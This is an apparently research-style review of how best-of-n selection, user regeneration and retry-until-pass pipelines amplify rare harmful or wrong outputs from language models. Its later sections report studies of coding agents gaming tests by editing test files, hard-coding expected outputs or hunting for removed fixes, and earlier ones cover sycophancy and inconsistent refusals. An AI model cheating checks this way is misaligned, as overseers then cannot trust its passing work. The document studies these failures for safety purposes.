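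### Why errors take over as n grows

A selector that ranked every answer correctly, with harm counted as bad, would not favour harmful answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Real scorers make mistakes, and picking the highest-scoring answer tends to select answers they have overrated.

For example, suppose a scorer ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score. The other answers are worth between 0 and 1, according to their rank.

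| n | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The scorer judges 99.9% of answers correctly in every row. Quality rises at first because there are good answers to find, then falls because almost every batch contains an answer the scorer misjudges.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n then picked answers by proxy score, and the gold model graded the winners.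 The gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence of best-of-n from a single call, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

On that curve the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so quality declines slowly. If quality peaked at n = 100, best-of-n would need about five million draws before the average answer was no better than an unselected one. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly with them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

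Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of the winner's apparent advantage is noise, but its true quality still rises with n. The second kind, which is needed to explain the fall, gets worse at the extremes. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better. Best-of-n would then select answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

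More training data for the scorer postpones the peak without raising it much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons, M, went from 600 to 300,000, the best gain achievable at any n grew roughly with the square root of log M. In their theory, the KL budget should grow like log M, so n in best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to M. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million would justify drawing a thousand times as many answers, which would raise the n-fold limit on the probability of a catastrophe a thousandfold, but the theoretical ceiling on quality would rise by only about 40%.

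Both experiments measure average quality as scored by another model. Neither measures rare harms, and real annotators make mistakes that a gold model doesn't represent.

### When the base model rarely gives good answers

How large n has to be depends on the model that supplies the answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a coverage coefficient, which is how many times as likely the answers you want would have to become, compared with a single call. If 1% of a model's answers are good, choosing only good ones makes each of them 100 times as likely, so the coefficient is 100. A small coefficient means the model already gives good answers often.

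When the target policy never makes any answer more than C times as likely, and quality runs from 0 to 1, they prove that the shortfall of best-of-n from that target is at most, up to a constant,

exp(−n/C) + √(n·ε²)

Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error over single-call answers. The exponential is roughly the chance that n draws produce no good answer. The square root comes from the n-fold limit, because selection can make the answers with the worst scoring errors up to n times as likely. The mean squared error over delivered answers can therefore be up to n times as large as over single-call answers.

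If a scorer's typical error, ε, is 0.01 and half the model's answers are good, about 9 draws bring the exponential down to 0.01, and the error term is 0.03. If only one answer in a hundred is good, it takes about 460 draws, and the error term is 0.21. The scorer is the same in both cases, but the extra draws on the harder prompt give the system more chances to select an answer the scorer has overrated. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so the bound's pessimism isn't just an artefact of the proof.

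Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern with a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. They drew up to 512 answers per problem and used OASST, an open reward model, to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The reward model ranked one long, well-laid-out solution with the wrong answer first out of 1,000, and ranked a short correct solution to another problem 976th.

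These accuracy figures can't show whether selection greatly amplifies rare errors. At its best on BigBench-Hard, the system was already wrong 83% of the time, so selection couldn't have made errors more than 1.2 times as likely. A harm that starts with a probability of one in 100,000 could increase by a much larger factor.

### Pessimistic scoring

Two remedies have the selector distrust high scores, and they do so in different ways.

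InferenceTimePessimism, a method from Huang and colleagues, weights answers by score instead of taking the highest-scoring one. An answer's weight is the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, divided by a setting β, or zero if the score is below the threshold. The method sets the threshold so that the weights average 1, then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer's weight is roughly the factor by which the method multiplies its probability. If scores run from 0 to 1, the weight can't exceed 1/β + 1, which is 11 when β = 0.1.

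This limit stays the same however many answers the program draws, so the method restrains rare harms much as a quantilizer does. In the running example, plain best-of-8,192 could deliver the catastrophe up to 8% of the time. With β = 0.1, that maximum would be about one in 9,000, provided the program estimates the threshold accurately. Huang and colleagues designed the method to protect average quality and did not test it on harms.

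They compared the two methods on maths and chemistry questions with a budget of 8,192 draws. With the model Phi-3-Mini and OASST as the scorer, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a larger and better scorer, best-of-n was slightly ahead, at 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were not significant, and the pessimistic method's results used the best β in each case. The best β depends on the scorer's error and the model's coverage, which a developer usually won't know. Yu and colleagues argue that the pessimistic method is too conservative, because it penalizes good but unusual answers along with bad ones and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

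Their remedy, which they call caution, keeps best-of-n but lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base model. The network does this badly for answers unlike those it has seen, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and the selector subtracts a multiple of that error from the score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, it peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0%, which is still far better than 1.7%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer did better, peaking at 22.9% and ending at 22.1%.

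The caution penalty takes little compute to run. Each answer needs two extra network passes, which can run in parallel with the scoring, and training needs unlabelled answers. Someone also has to choose the penalty's weight. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best, on a scale where 0 is the reward model alone and 1 is the penalty alone, but the BigBench-Hard result shows that the right weight depends on how good the scorer is at the task.

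The method assumes that scoring errors occur on unusual answers. This helps a safety guarantee in one respect, because an act the imitator performs once in 100,000 answers is unusual by definition. But the network measures whether an answer looks unusual to the reward model. Code with a hidden flaw can look like any other code, and the method would then leave its score unchanged. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested only reasoning tasks.

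*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* combines several reward models, which relies on a different assumption, that the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same comparisons may well share their errors, and using several models multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

### Refusing every candidate

Best-of-n always returns something, even if all n answers are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace this to how reward models learn. Annotators choose the better of two answers, so the model learns which is better but not whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee also let annotators reject both answers, and train the reward model so that a score above zero means "better than nothing".

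In one experiment, a tiny language model, Gemma 3 270M, continued negative film reviews, and a sentiment classifier that rewarded positive text stood in for the annotators. With ordinary best-of-n, average quality rose as n went from 1 to 32. But the number of false acceptances, in which the delivered text was bad although the reward model rated it acceptable, also rose, from 104 to 210 out of 1,000 prompts, an amplification factor of 2.0. The n-fold limit would allow a factor of 32, but here it couldn't have exceeded 10 because about a tenth of single answers already failed in this way.

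Rho and Lee's remedy is to raise the threshold as n grows. They collected the scores of the model's answers to prompts on which it hardly ever wrote anything acceptable. They then set the threshold so that the best of n such answers would clear it only as often as a single answer clears zero. The threshold was 0.26 for n = 4 and 0.75 for n = 32. The program draws answers in batches, stops as soon as one clears the threshold, and can return nothing if none does. With two batches of 16, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

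The calibration required 150 answers to each of up to 500 candidate prompts, and the annotators' third choice needs a new kind of training data. A product also needs a fallback when every candidate fails, such as passing the question to a person. The method assumes that the calibration prompts resemble the hard ones it will meet later, and it relies on the reward model to decide which prompts are hard and which answers are acceptable. Raising the threshold removes bad answers whose scores are slightly too high, but not harmful answers that score near the maximum, which are the ones a large n makes most likely.

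## Users who regenerate answers

In best-of-n, a program decides in advance how many answers to draw, then scores all of them. With a "regenerate" button, the user does the selecting, reading one answer at a time and drawing another only if they don't like it, so the number of draws depends on the answers they have seen so far.

The regenerate button usually sends the same prompt to the model again. The model keeps no record of its first attempt, so the second answer has the same distribution as the first. Pasting the question into a new chat has much the same effect. Some products may do more than resample. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that the researchers avoided the button because the chatbot tended to make its new answer deliberately different. If a product asks the model to vary its answer, it changes the prompt, and a bound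 for the original prompt doesn't cover the new one.

### What the stopping rule does

The limit n·Q(E) needs a fixed n. For a person who stops when they like, a similar limit holds with the average number of draws in place of n. The person decides to draw again before seeing the next answer, so the chance that an i-th draw happens and lands in E is the chance that it happens times Q(E). Adding this up over every i gives

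probability that the kept answer is in E ≤ (average number of draws) × Q(E)

This holds however the person decides, even if they go back to an earlier answer. In the running example, people who draw three answers on average would keep a catastrophic one at most once in about 33,000 prompts, compared with once in 100,000 for people who take the first answer.

How close they come to that limit depends on what makes them stop. Suppose a person accepts answers in general with probability A, accepts answers from E with probability a, and keeps drawing until they accept something. In each round, they accept an answer from E with probability Q(E)·a, and accept some answer or other with probability A. Every round is alike, so

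amplification factor = a / A

and the average number of draws is 1/A.

Suppose users ask a chatbot about a mistaken belief they hold, and the model corrects them in 90% of its answers and agrees with them in 10%. They accept 90% of the answers that agree and 30% of those that correct them, so the overall acceptance rate A is 0.36. They draw 2.8 answers on average before accepting one, and 25% of the answers they keep support the mistake, up from 10%, so the factor is 2.5. This happens even though the users aren't trying to get a false answer and are only less likely to accept an unwelcome one.

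Regenerating can make answers more confident in the same way. If a model asked for an obscure birthday answers "I don't know" 80% of the time and guesses a date 20% of the time, a user who regenerates until a date appears will always end up with a guess, after five draws on average. A user who compared the draws would learn more, because several different dates are good evidence that the dates are guesses.

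The rule also improves answers in any respect the person can judge, so a programmer who regenerates until the code is easy to read gets more readable code.

### What people like

The formula amplifies agreement only if people accept agreeable answers more readily, and several studies suggest they do. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic (agreeing with and flattering the user), one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to go on talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. If the three styles had been equally likely answers from one model, this choice would have made sycophantic answers 1.6 times as common, where the maximum possible is 3 times. People who picked the sycophantic system were more likely than the others to say that it understood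 them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They were choosing a system for a longer conversation, so the preference may be weaker for a single factual answer.

Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) put more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and integrity. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful. But in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants became suspicious of an assistant that always agreed, and one compared it to a "yes man". Such a person has a lower a for agreement, and regenerating could then reduce agreement.

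Checking the answer afterwards may not undo the selection. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, people who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model got wrong, but no better overall. A product that showed two conflicting draws side by side might help similarly, but the researchers did not test this.

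People also respond to things other than the text. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site sometimes generated a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, and sometimes showed a stored answer at once. The 265 texts shown both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often. If users who regenerate answers judge them this way, part of their selection doesn't depend on content, which dilutes any preference they have for agreement or quality.

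### How often people press the button

No company seems to have published how often its users regenerate answers, so outsiders can't estimate the average number of draws. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines a "retry rate" for the companion app Chai, the fraction of responses that users regenerated at least once, but reports only how it changed between versions. The researchers also released data from 50 million partial conversations that record whether the user asked for a new answer, so someone could calculate the rate for that app at that time. That rate would probably be a poor guide to how people use an assistant at work.

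In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 62.9% said they had given feedback after regenerating a response, so at least that share had regenerated one. The survey doesn't show how often they did so, and its sample was young, mostly male and recruited partly from forums for AI enthusiasts.

Counting draws one conversation at a time can miss repeated requests. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, traced how people edited and resubmitted story prompts in WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million ChatGPT conversations. They linked each prompt to the most similar earlier version. In 94.2% of cases the earlier version was in a different conversation, so a per-conversation count would have missed it. However, story writers are unusually persistent, and most of them were changing the request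 rather than repeating it, so most of these resubmissions are not fresh draws from one prompt. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports a 44.4% reformulation rate among a creative assistant's chat users, but they too mostly wanted to adjust what they had been given, for example to make it bluer.

A low retry rate doesn't prove that there was little selection, because a company can select among answers before users see them. Irvine and colleagues trained a small scoring model to predict which answers users would regenerate, had the chatbot draw four answers each time, and showed only the one users were predicted to be least likely to regenerate. Compared with no scoring model, the share of users still active after 30 days rose by 24.7% and retries fell by 7.9%, although every answer users saw had now been selected from four.

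Companies can also use presses of the regenerate button as training data. In 2023, ChatGPT asked people who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. In *The Reroll Button as a Product Decision*, a post on a software engineer's blog, Pan (2026) warns that a log of what people kept doesn't show why they rejected the rest. Someone may have discarded an answer for being wrong or for being too blunt. Pan adds that when OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had become sycophantic in April 2025, it said that user feedback often favoured more agreeable responses. If E is an agreeable answer, training on such data would raise Q(E) itself, so even people who never regenerate would get such answers more often.

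### Refusals that change from draw to draw

A stopping rule can change the outcome only if answers differ between draws. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's decision to refuse varies. The study used 876 harmful requests from two public test sets and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The seed starts the random number generator, so five seeds at one temperature amount to five independent draws. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

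The table gives the percentage of requests for which the label changed at least once.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The headline result, that 18–28% of requests got different decisions, mixes temperatures. Someone pressing "regenerate" normally stays at one temperature, so the single-temperature columns describe their situation better. Those columns use only five draws per request. Even if all five get the same label, the chance that the next draw gets a different one could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With more draws, more requests would have shown a change.

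Many of the changes were mild. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Models complied least often (3.0% of the time) at the highest temperature, so more variation did not mean more harm on average. Larsen suspects that some of the answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

Copyright requests stood out when Larsen sorted the requests by keyword. Of the 112 about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen attributes this to the models' training, which he says left it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. If so, regeneration would have the most effect on requests that the model's developers hadn't decided how to handle. The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because together with the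 rates for hacking and misinformation they imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest overall rate Larsen reports for any one model implies only about 125.

The judge also added noise. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, the judge gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which the model's five answers matched exactly. Larsen had a second AI judge label the answers of two models. Keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed cut the rate of changed decisions from 26.8% to 17.5%, but it also discarded answers that really were borderline. The study has a single author, no human labels and no users, and its models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be more consistent. It shows that, at least with models like these, a person who regenerates answers would often have different decisions to choose from, but it doesn't show which ones people would keep.

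### When asking again selects nothing

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next word, so regenerating an answer should produce the same text. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word is picked. Larsen found that all five runs at temperature 0 gave identical text for 73.4% of requests with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. A team that relies on deterministic output to rule out selection should therefore check that repeated runs give the same text.

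Caching avoids a new draw from the model. When somebody repeats a prompt on compar:IA, the site sometimes replays the model's earlier answer word for word. A person who always got the stored answer would see only one draw, however many times they asked, so the bound depends on the number of fresh answers, not the number of requests.

A cache gives everybody who asks the same question the same stored answer, so if that answer is the one in 100,000 that is catastrophic, they all get it. Each user's probability of getting a catastrophic answer is still the same as for a single call, as long as nothing influenced which answer the cache kept. A cache that kept the answer people had rated highest would not meet that condition, because it would be another selector.

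### Asking a person the same question again

Part of the amplification disappears if the imitator is compared with a person who also gets n tries, as with the writer of n drafts. For regeneration, that suggests a comparison with a human who is asked the same question n times. But a human remembers being asked, so the tenth answer depends on the first nine. A pharmacist who has refused to sell a medicine without a prescription will recognise the customer who comes back an hour later with the same request. By the fourth visit the pharmacist will be suspicious, and may refuse to discuss it. Memory doesn't always make a person safer, though, because some people give in to pestering.

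The difference can be large even for a perfect imitator. Suppose a pharmacist would agree to the first request with probability 1%, and each repetition halves that chance. The probability that the pharmacist ever agrees is below 2%, however often the customer returns. An imitator that copied the response to the first request exactly would have a 1% chance of agreeing on every draw, and so a 63% chance of agreeing at least once in a hundred draws.

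When a user regenerates an answer, the imitator copies a pharmacist who forgets each visit. Each new answer still responds to an ordinary first request, so the per-call guarantee holds for it. But no such pharmacist exists, and the training data has no record of how one behaved over a hundred visits. Anyone using this pharmacist as the standard has to calculate that behaviour from single answers.

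A model trained on many people's writing may be less safe under repeated requests than even a person without memory. Suppose that 1% of pharmacists would always agree to a request and the rest never would. A customer who picks one forgetful pharmacist at random and asks a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, because that pharmacist either always agrees or never does. The model copies the whole profession, so each regenerated answer in effect comes from a new pharmacist who doesn't know about the earlier requests, and the chance of at least one agreement in a hundred answers is 63% again. If the training data has one answer from each pharmacist, it can't distinguish this profession from one in which every member agrees 1% of the time. H(E) is 1% in both cases, so a bound on single answers can't distinguish them either.

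For the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, the choice of person hardly matters, because imitation error makes up nearly all of the bound either way. It matters much more for requests that people sometimes grant, and for a ratio guarantee, where the whole bound is a multiple of the demonstrator's probability.

The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed avoids this problem because it is never reset. A hundred repeated requests belong to one history, and the demonstrator it is compared with remembers them all. Pressing a "regenerate" button resets the model. A chat product could restore some of the memory by leaving the earlier requests in the prompt, and human writing has plenty of examples of people responding to someone who keeps asking. Opening a new chat would erase that memory again unless the product carried the requests over, and nearly all the revised story prompts that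 Deshmukh and colleagues traced had moved to a different conversation.

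## Pipelines that retry until a check passes

A person regenerates answers until they like one, while an automated pipeline retries until an answer passes a check. The check might be a test suite for code, a parser that accepts only valid JSON (a standard data format) or a second model that looks for harmful content. The scaffold, the program that prompts the model and runs its tools, also controls whether to try again.

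### The loop

The scaffold draws an answer from the model and runs the check. If the answer passes, the scaffold delivers it. If it fails, the scaffold discards it and draws again with the same prompt, until an answer passes or the number of draws reaches the retry cap, K. If all K draws fail, the scaffold delivers nothing. This is the simplest version. Some scaffolds instead paste the error message into the next prompt, so the distribution changes from draw to draw.

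Let s be the pass probability, the chance that a single draw passes. With no cap on retries, the loop works like a user who regenerates until satisfied, with s in place of the user's acceptance rate. Each passing answer is 1/s times as likely as in a single call and failing answers never appear, so the output follows the model's own distribution conditioned on passing. The loop needs 1/s draws on average, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives a running time of that order.

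The log-ratio is log(1/s) for every delivered answer, where s is the probability that a single answer passes the check, so the KL divergence from a single call is exactly log(1/s). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves this, and that no other distribution that always passes the check has a smaller KL divergence from the model. A 1% pass probability gives 4.6 nats, the same as a quantilizer with q = 1/100. An uncapped loop is a quantilizer that samples from the fraction s of answers that pass. A quantilizer's designer chooses this fraction in advance, but in a retry loop it depends on the difficulty of the task, so the loop moves the output furthest from the model on the hardest tasks.

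With a cap, the first draw delivers a passing answer y with probability Q(y), the second with probability (1−s)·Q(y), and so on. Adding up the K terms multiplies the probability of y by

(1 − (1−s)ᴷ) / s

This is also the average number of draws, so it can't exceed K, and it can't exceed 1/s, the value without a cap. So for any event E,

probability that the task delivers an answer in E ≤ min(K, 1/s) × Q(E)

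In the running example, where Q(E) is about one in 100,000, a loop with K = 100 could produce the catastrophe on up to one hard task in a thousand, the same limit as for best-of-100. On a task with a 50% pass probability, the limit is one in 50,000 for any K above 1.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a given prompt, raising K increases the chance of at least one pass in K draws, 1 − (1−s)ᴷ, but doesn't change the distribution of the answers that pass. The guarantee for a delivered answer is (H(E) + δ)/s, whatever K is. With the running numbers and s = 0.15%, this bound is one in 150. If s is smaller than δ, the bound exceeds 1, so every accepted answer could come from imitation error, even when the imitator is very good.

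As with the writer of n drafts, the imitator can be compared with a person in the same loop, such as a contractor who forgets each failed attempt and whose client rejects everything that fails the tests. A perfect imitator would match this contractor exactly, but with an imperfect one, the probability of any event among delivered answers can differ from the contractor's by up to δ/s. At s = 0.15%, an imitation error δ of one in 100,000 allows a difference of up to 0.67 percentage points.

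### One cheat in 2,000 calls, a third of accepted answers

Some code passes a test suite without working, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Suppose that on a hard task a model passes with working code in 0.1% of draws and by cheating in 0.05%, so s, the chance that a draw passes, is 0.15%. The loop then has these outcomes.

| Retry cap K | Honest solution | Cheat | Nothing |
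|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.85% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 4.6% | 86.1% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% | 25.9% | 22.3% |
| No cap | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

In single-call tests, this model would pass the check by cheating once in 2,000 calls. Yet in every row, a third of the accepted answers are cheats, because that share is the cheating pass rate divided by s, the overall pass rate per call. On an easy task with the same cheating rate and a 50% honest pass rate, the share is 0.1%.

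Most pipelines handle a mixture of tasks, and then K does affect the overall share of accepted answers that are cheats. A pipeline given 1,000 of the easy tasks and 1,000 of the hard ones accepts about 502 answers with one draw per task, of which one is a cheat (0.2%). With K = 100 it accepts about 1,139, of which 47 are cheats (4.2%), and with K = 1,000 it accepts about 1,777, of which 260 are cheats (14.6%). The share rises because almost all the extra draws go to hard tasks.

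For the same reason, a high number of failed attempts is a warning sign. After twenty draws, the pipeline has almost certainly finished all the easy tasks, so about a third of the answers it accepts later are cheats. A reviewer with limited time should check those late answers first. A cap of five draws would deliver 97% of the easy tasks and a cheat on at most 0.25% of the hard ones, but it would leave more than 99% of the hard tasks undone.

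### How often coding agents cheat

Some experiments use tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so any agent that passes has cheated. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as recognising palindromes. Each had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed each agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and told it that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or if its final code passed the contradictory test.

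Each of the five models made 120 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of them, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The researchers later added Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in 100% of attempts, and Kimi K3, which cheated in 69%.

At DeepSeek's rate, a loop with K = 3 would deliver a cheat on 96% of such tasks. The clean record of the two Claude models doesn't rule out the same result with more draws. If they cheated once in 100 attempts on average, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no cheating in 240 attempts, and a loop with K = 100 would deliver a cheat 63% of the time. The loop would also discard all 238 honest reports, because the accompanying code failed a test. People will usually listen to a human contractor who says that a test is wrong, but a scaffold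 that reads only the test results can't take such a report into account.

In a follow-up with all seven models, Ozer and Nti added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that leaving the test failing and reporting the conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in 280 attempts, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them. A retry loop would still need a check that stops it when the agent reports a conflict.

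Reading the agents' reports would catch only some cheats. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts, but Gemini did so in none of its 120. Protecting the test files would not have helped much either, because GPT-5.6, Gemini and Kimi never edited them and instead changed their own code to fit the faulty test.

Telling a model how the check works can change the answers it generates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, also gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and a rule against cheating. Of the agents that read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. At those rates, a loop would take an average of about two draws to reach a cheat with the sentence and seventeen without it. A per-call cheating rate measured without the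 pipeline's own instructions could therefore be far too low.

Ordinary tasks have honest solutions, so cheats make up a smaller share of the passing answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, between 0% and 2.1% of submissions hard-coded the test answers. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions or contradicted the problem statement, between 22% and 44% did. The invented example above used the same cheating rate for easy and hard tasks. If agents cheat more when they can't succeed honestly, the real difference between easy and hard tasks is larger than in that example.

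Gabor and colleagues also held back some of the tests to see whether they would expose cheats. Seventy submissions from Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed the visible tests on problems with sound tests. One of these had hardcoded answers, and six used a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem, such as always returning 0 for large inputs. The held-back tests caught the hardcoded submission and three of the rules of thumb but missed the other three. Held-back tests also lose their value if the scaffold retries whenever one fails, because the loop then selects for any submission that passes them, including cheats.

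A demanding check can make an ordinary task impossible to do honestly. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that were told to build predictive models and score as high as they could on a public test set. In two of the three kinds of task, an honest model could predict part of the answer, and a planted flaw in the data let an agent look up the rest. In the third, the labels were coin flips. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as cheating, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no pass mark, but if a pipeline required a higher score than an honest model could reach, honest models would almost never pass and nearly every accepted model would be a cheat.

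Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate by 6.2 percentage points, a much weaker effect than Ozer and Nti's sentence had. This may be because agents under the BaitBench rule still had to aim for the highest score without the shortcuts, whereas Ozer and Nti's sentence gave agents an acceptable way to fail. The models and tasks also differed.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. The study used 20 tasks from large software projects such as Linux, chosen because earlier runs had sometimes solved them and sometimes failed. Retries help most on tasks like these. Gui had removed the real fixes from the environment, but nearly every model searched for them in at least some runs. The models looked first in the project's version history, then in the raw storage behind that history, then on the rest of the disk.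 No model tried to cheat on two of the tasks, both of which were among those with the most consistent results. Claude Opus 4.8 searched outside the project on only one task, and Gui considered that search ordinary engineering. Because the searches couldn't succeed, the study doesn't show how many accepted answers would have been cheats in a pipeline where the fixes could be found.

A model trained on accepted answers can also learn to cheat from the cheats among them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve arithmetic puzzles in an environment where it could also edit the file that checked the answer. They collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2% were cheats. They trained smaller models on these attempts, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing. Several models that had not learned to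 cheat from reinforcement learning alone now cheated, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 96% of its final test answers. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, hardly cheated at all. When a model is trained on accepted answers, its demonstrator is the whole pipeline, so H(E) in its guarantee is the rate after selection.

### Checks that look for harm

When a pipeline retries without a limit, as when users regenerate, answers that pass the check more often than average become more common, and answers that pass less often become rarer. Cheating answers pass a test suite much more often than the average answer to a hard problem, so the loop makes them more common. If the check is designed to reject harmful answers, the loop makes harmful answers rarer.

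Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a loop in which several copies of a language model vote on each answer. If too few approve, the generator tries again. Let b be the share of bad answers in single calls, p_b the chance that a bad answer passes the vote and p_g the chance that a good one does. The share of bad answers among those delivered is

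b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1−b)·p_g)

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's next reply was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. A single checker approved 21% of the wrong replies and 73% of the correct ones. With six checkers voting, only 15.6% of 1,000 accepted replies were wrong. The retry loop generated 2,405 replies to get those 1,000, and each accepted reply cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their predicted failure rates match their formula only if the threshold is three. With that threshold, a wrong reply passes 11% of the time and a correct one 95%.

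In the second test, a customer-service bot had to keep a passcode secret from a user trying to extract it. Of the 1,000 accepted replies, 3.2% leaked something, compared with 168 (14.8%) of the 1,137 replies the bot generated during the test. This is a fairer comparison than the bot's earlier trials, where it leaked in 11 of 50 (22%).

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises. On their more cautious estimate, reducing it to one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked reply in the first test and 160 times as much in the second. The proof assumes that the checkers vote independently, with a fixed approval rate for each answer, and that the answer they approve most often is safe. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that this answer is safe when there are so many possible answers.

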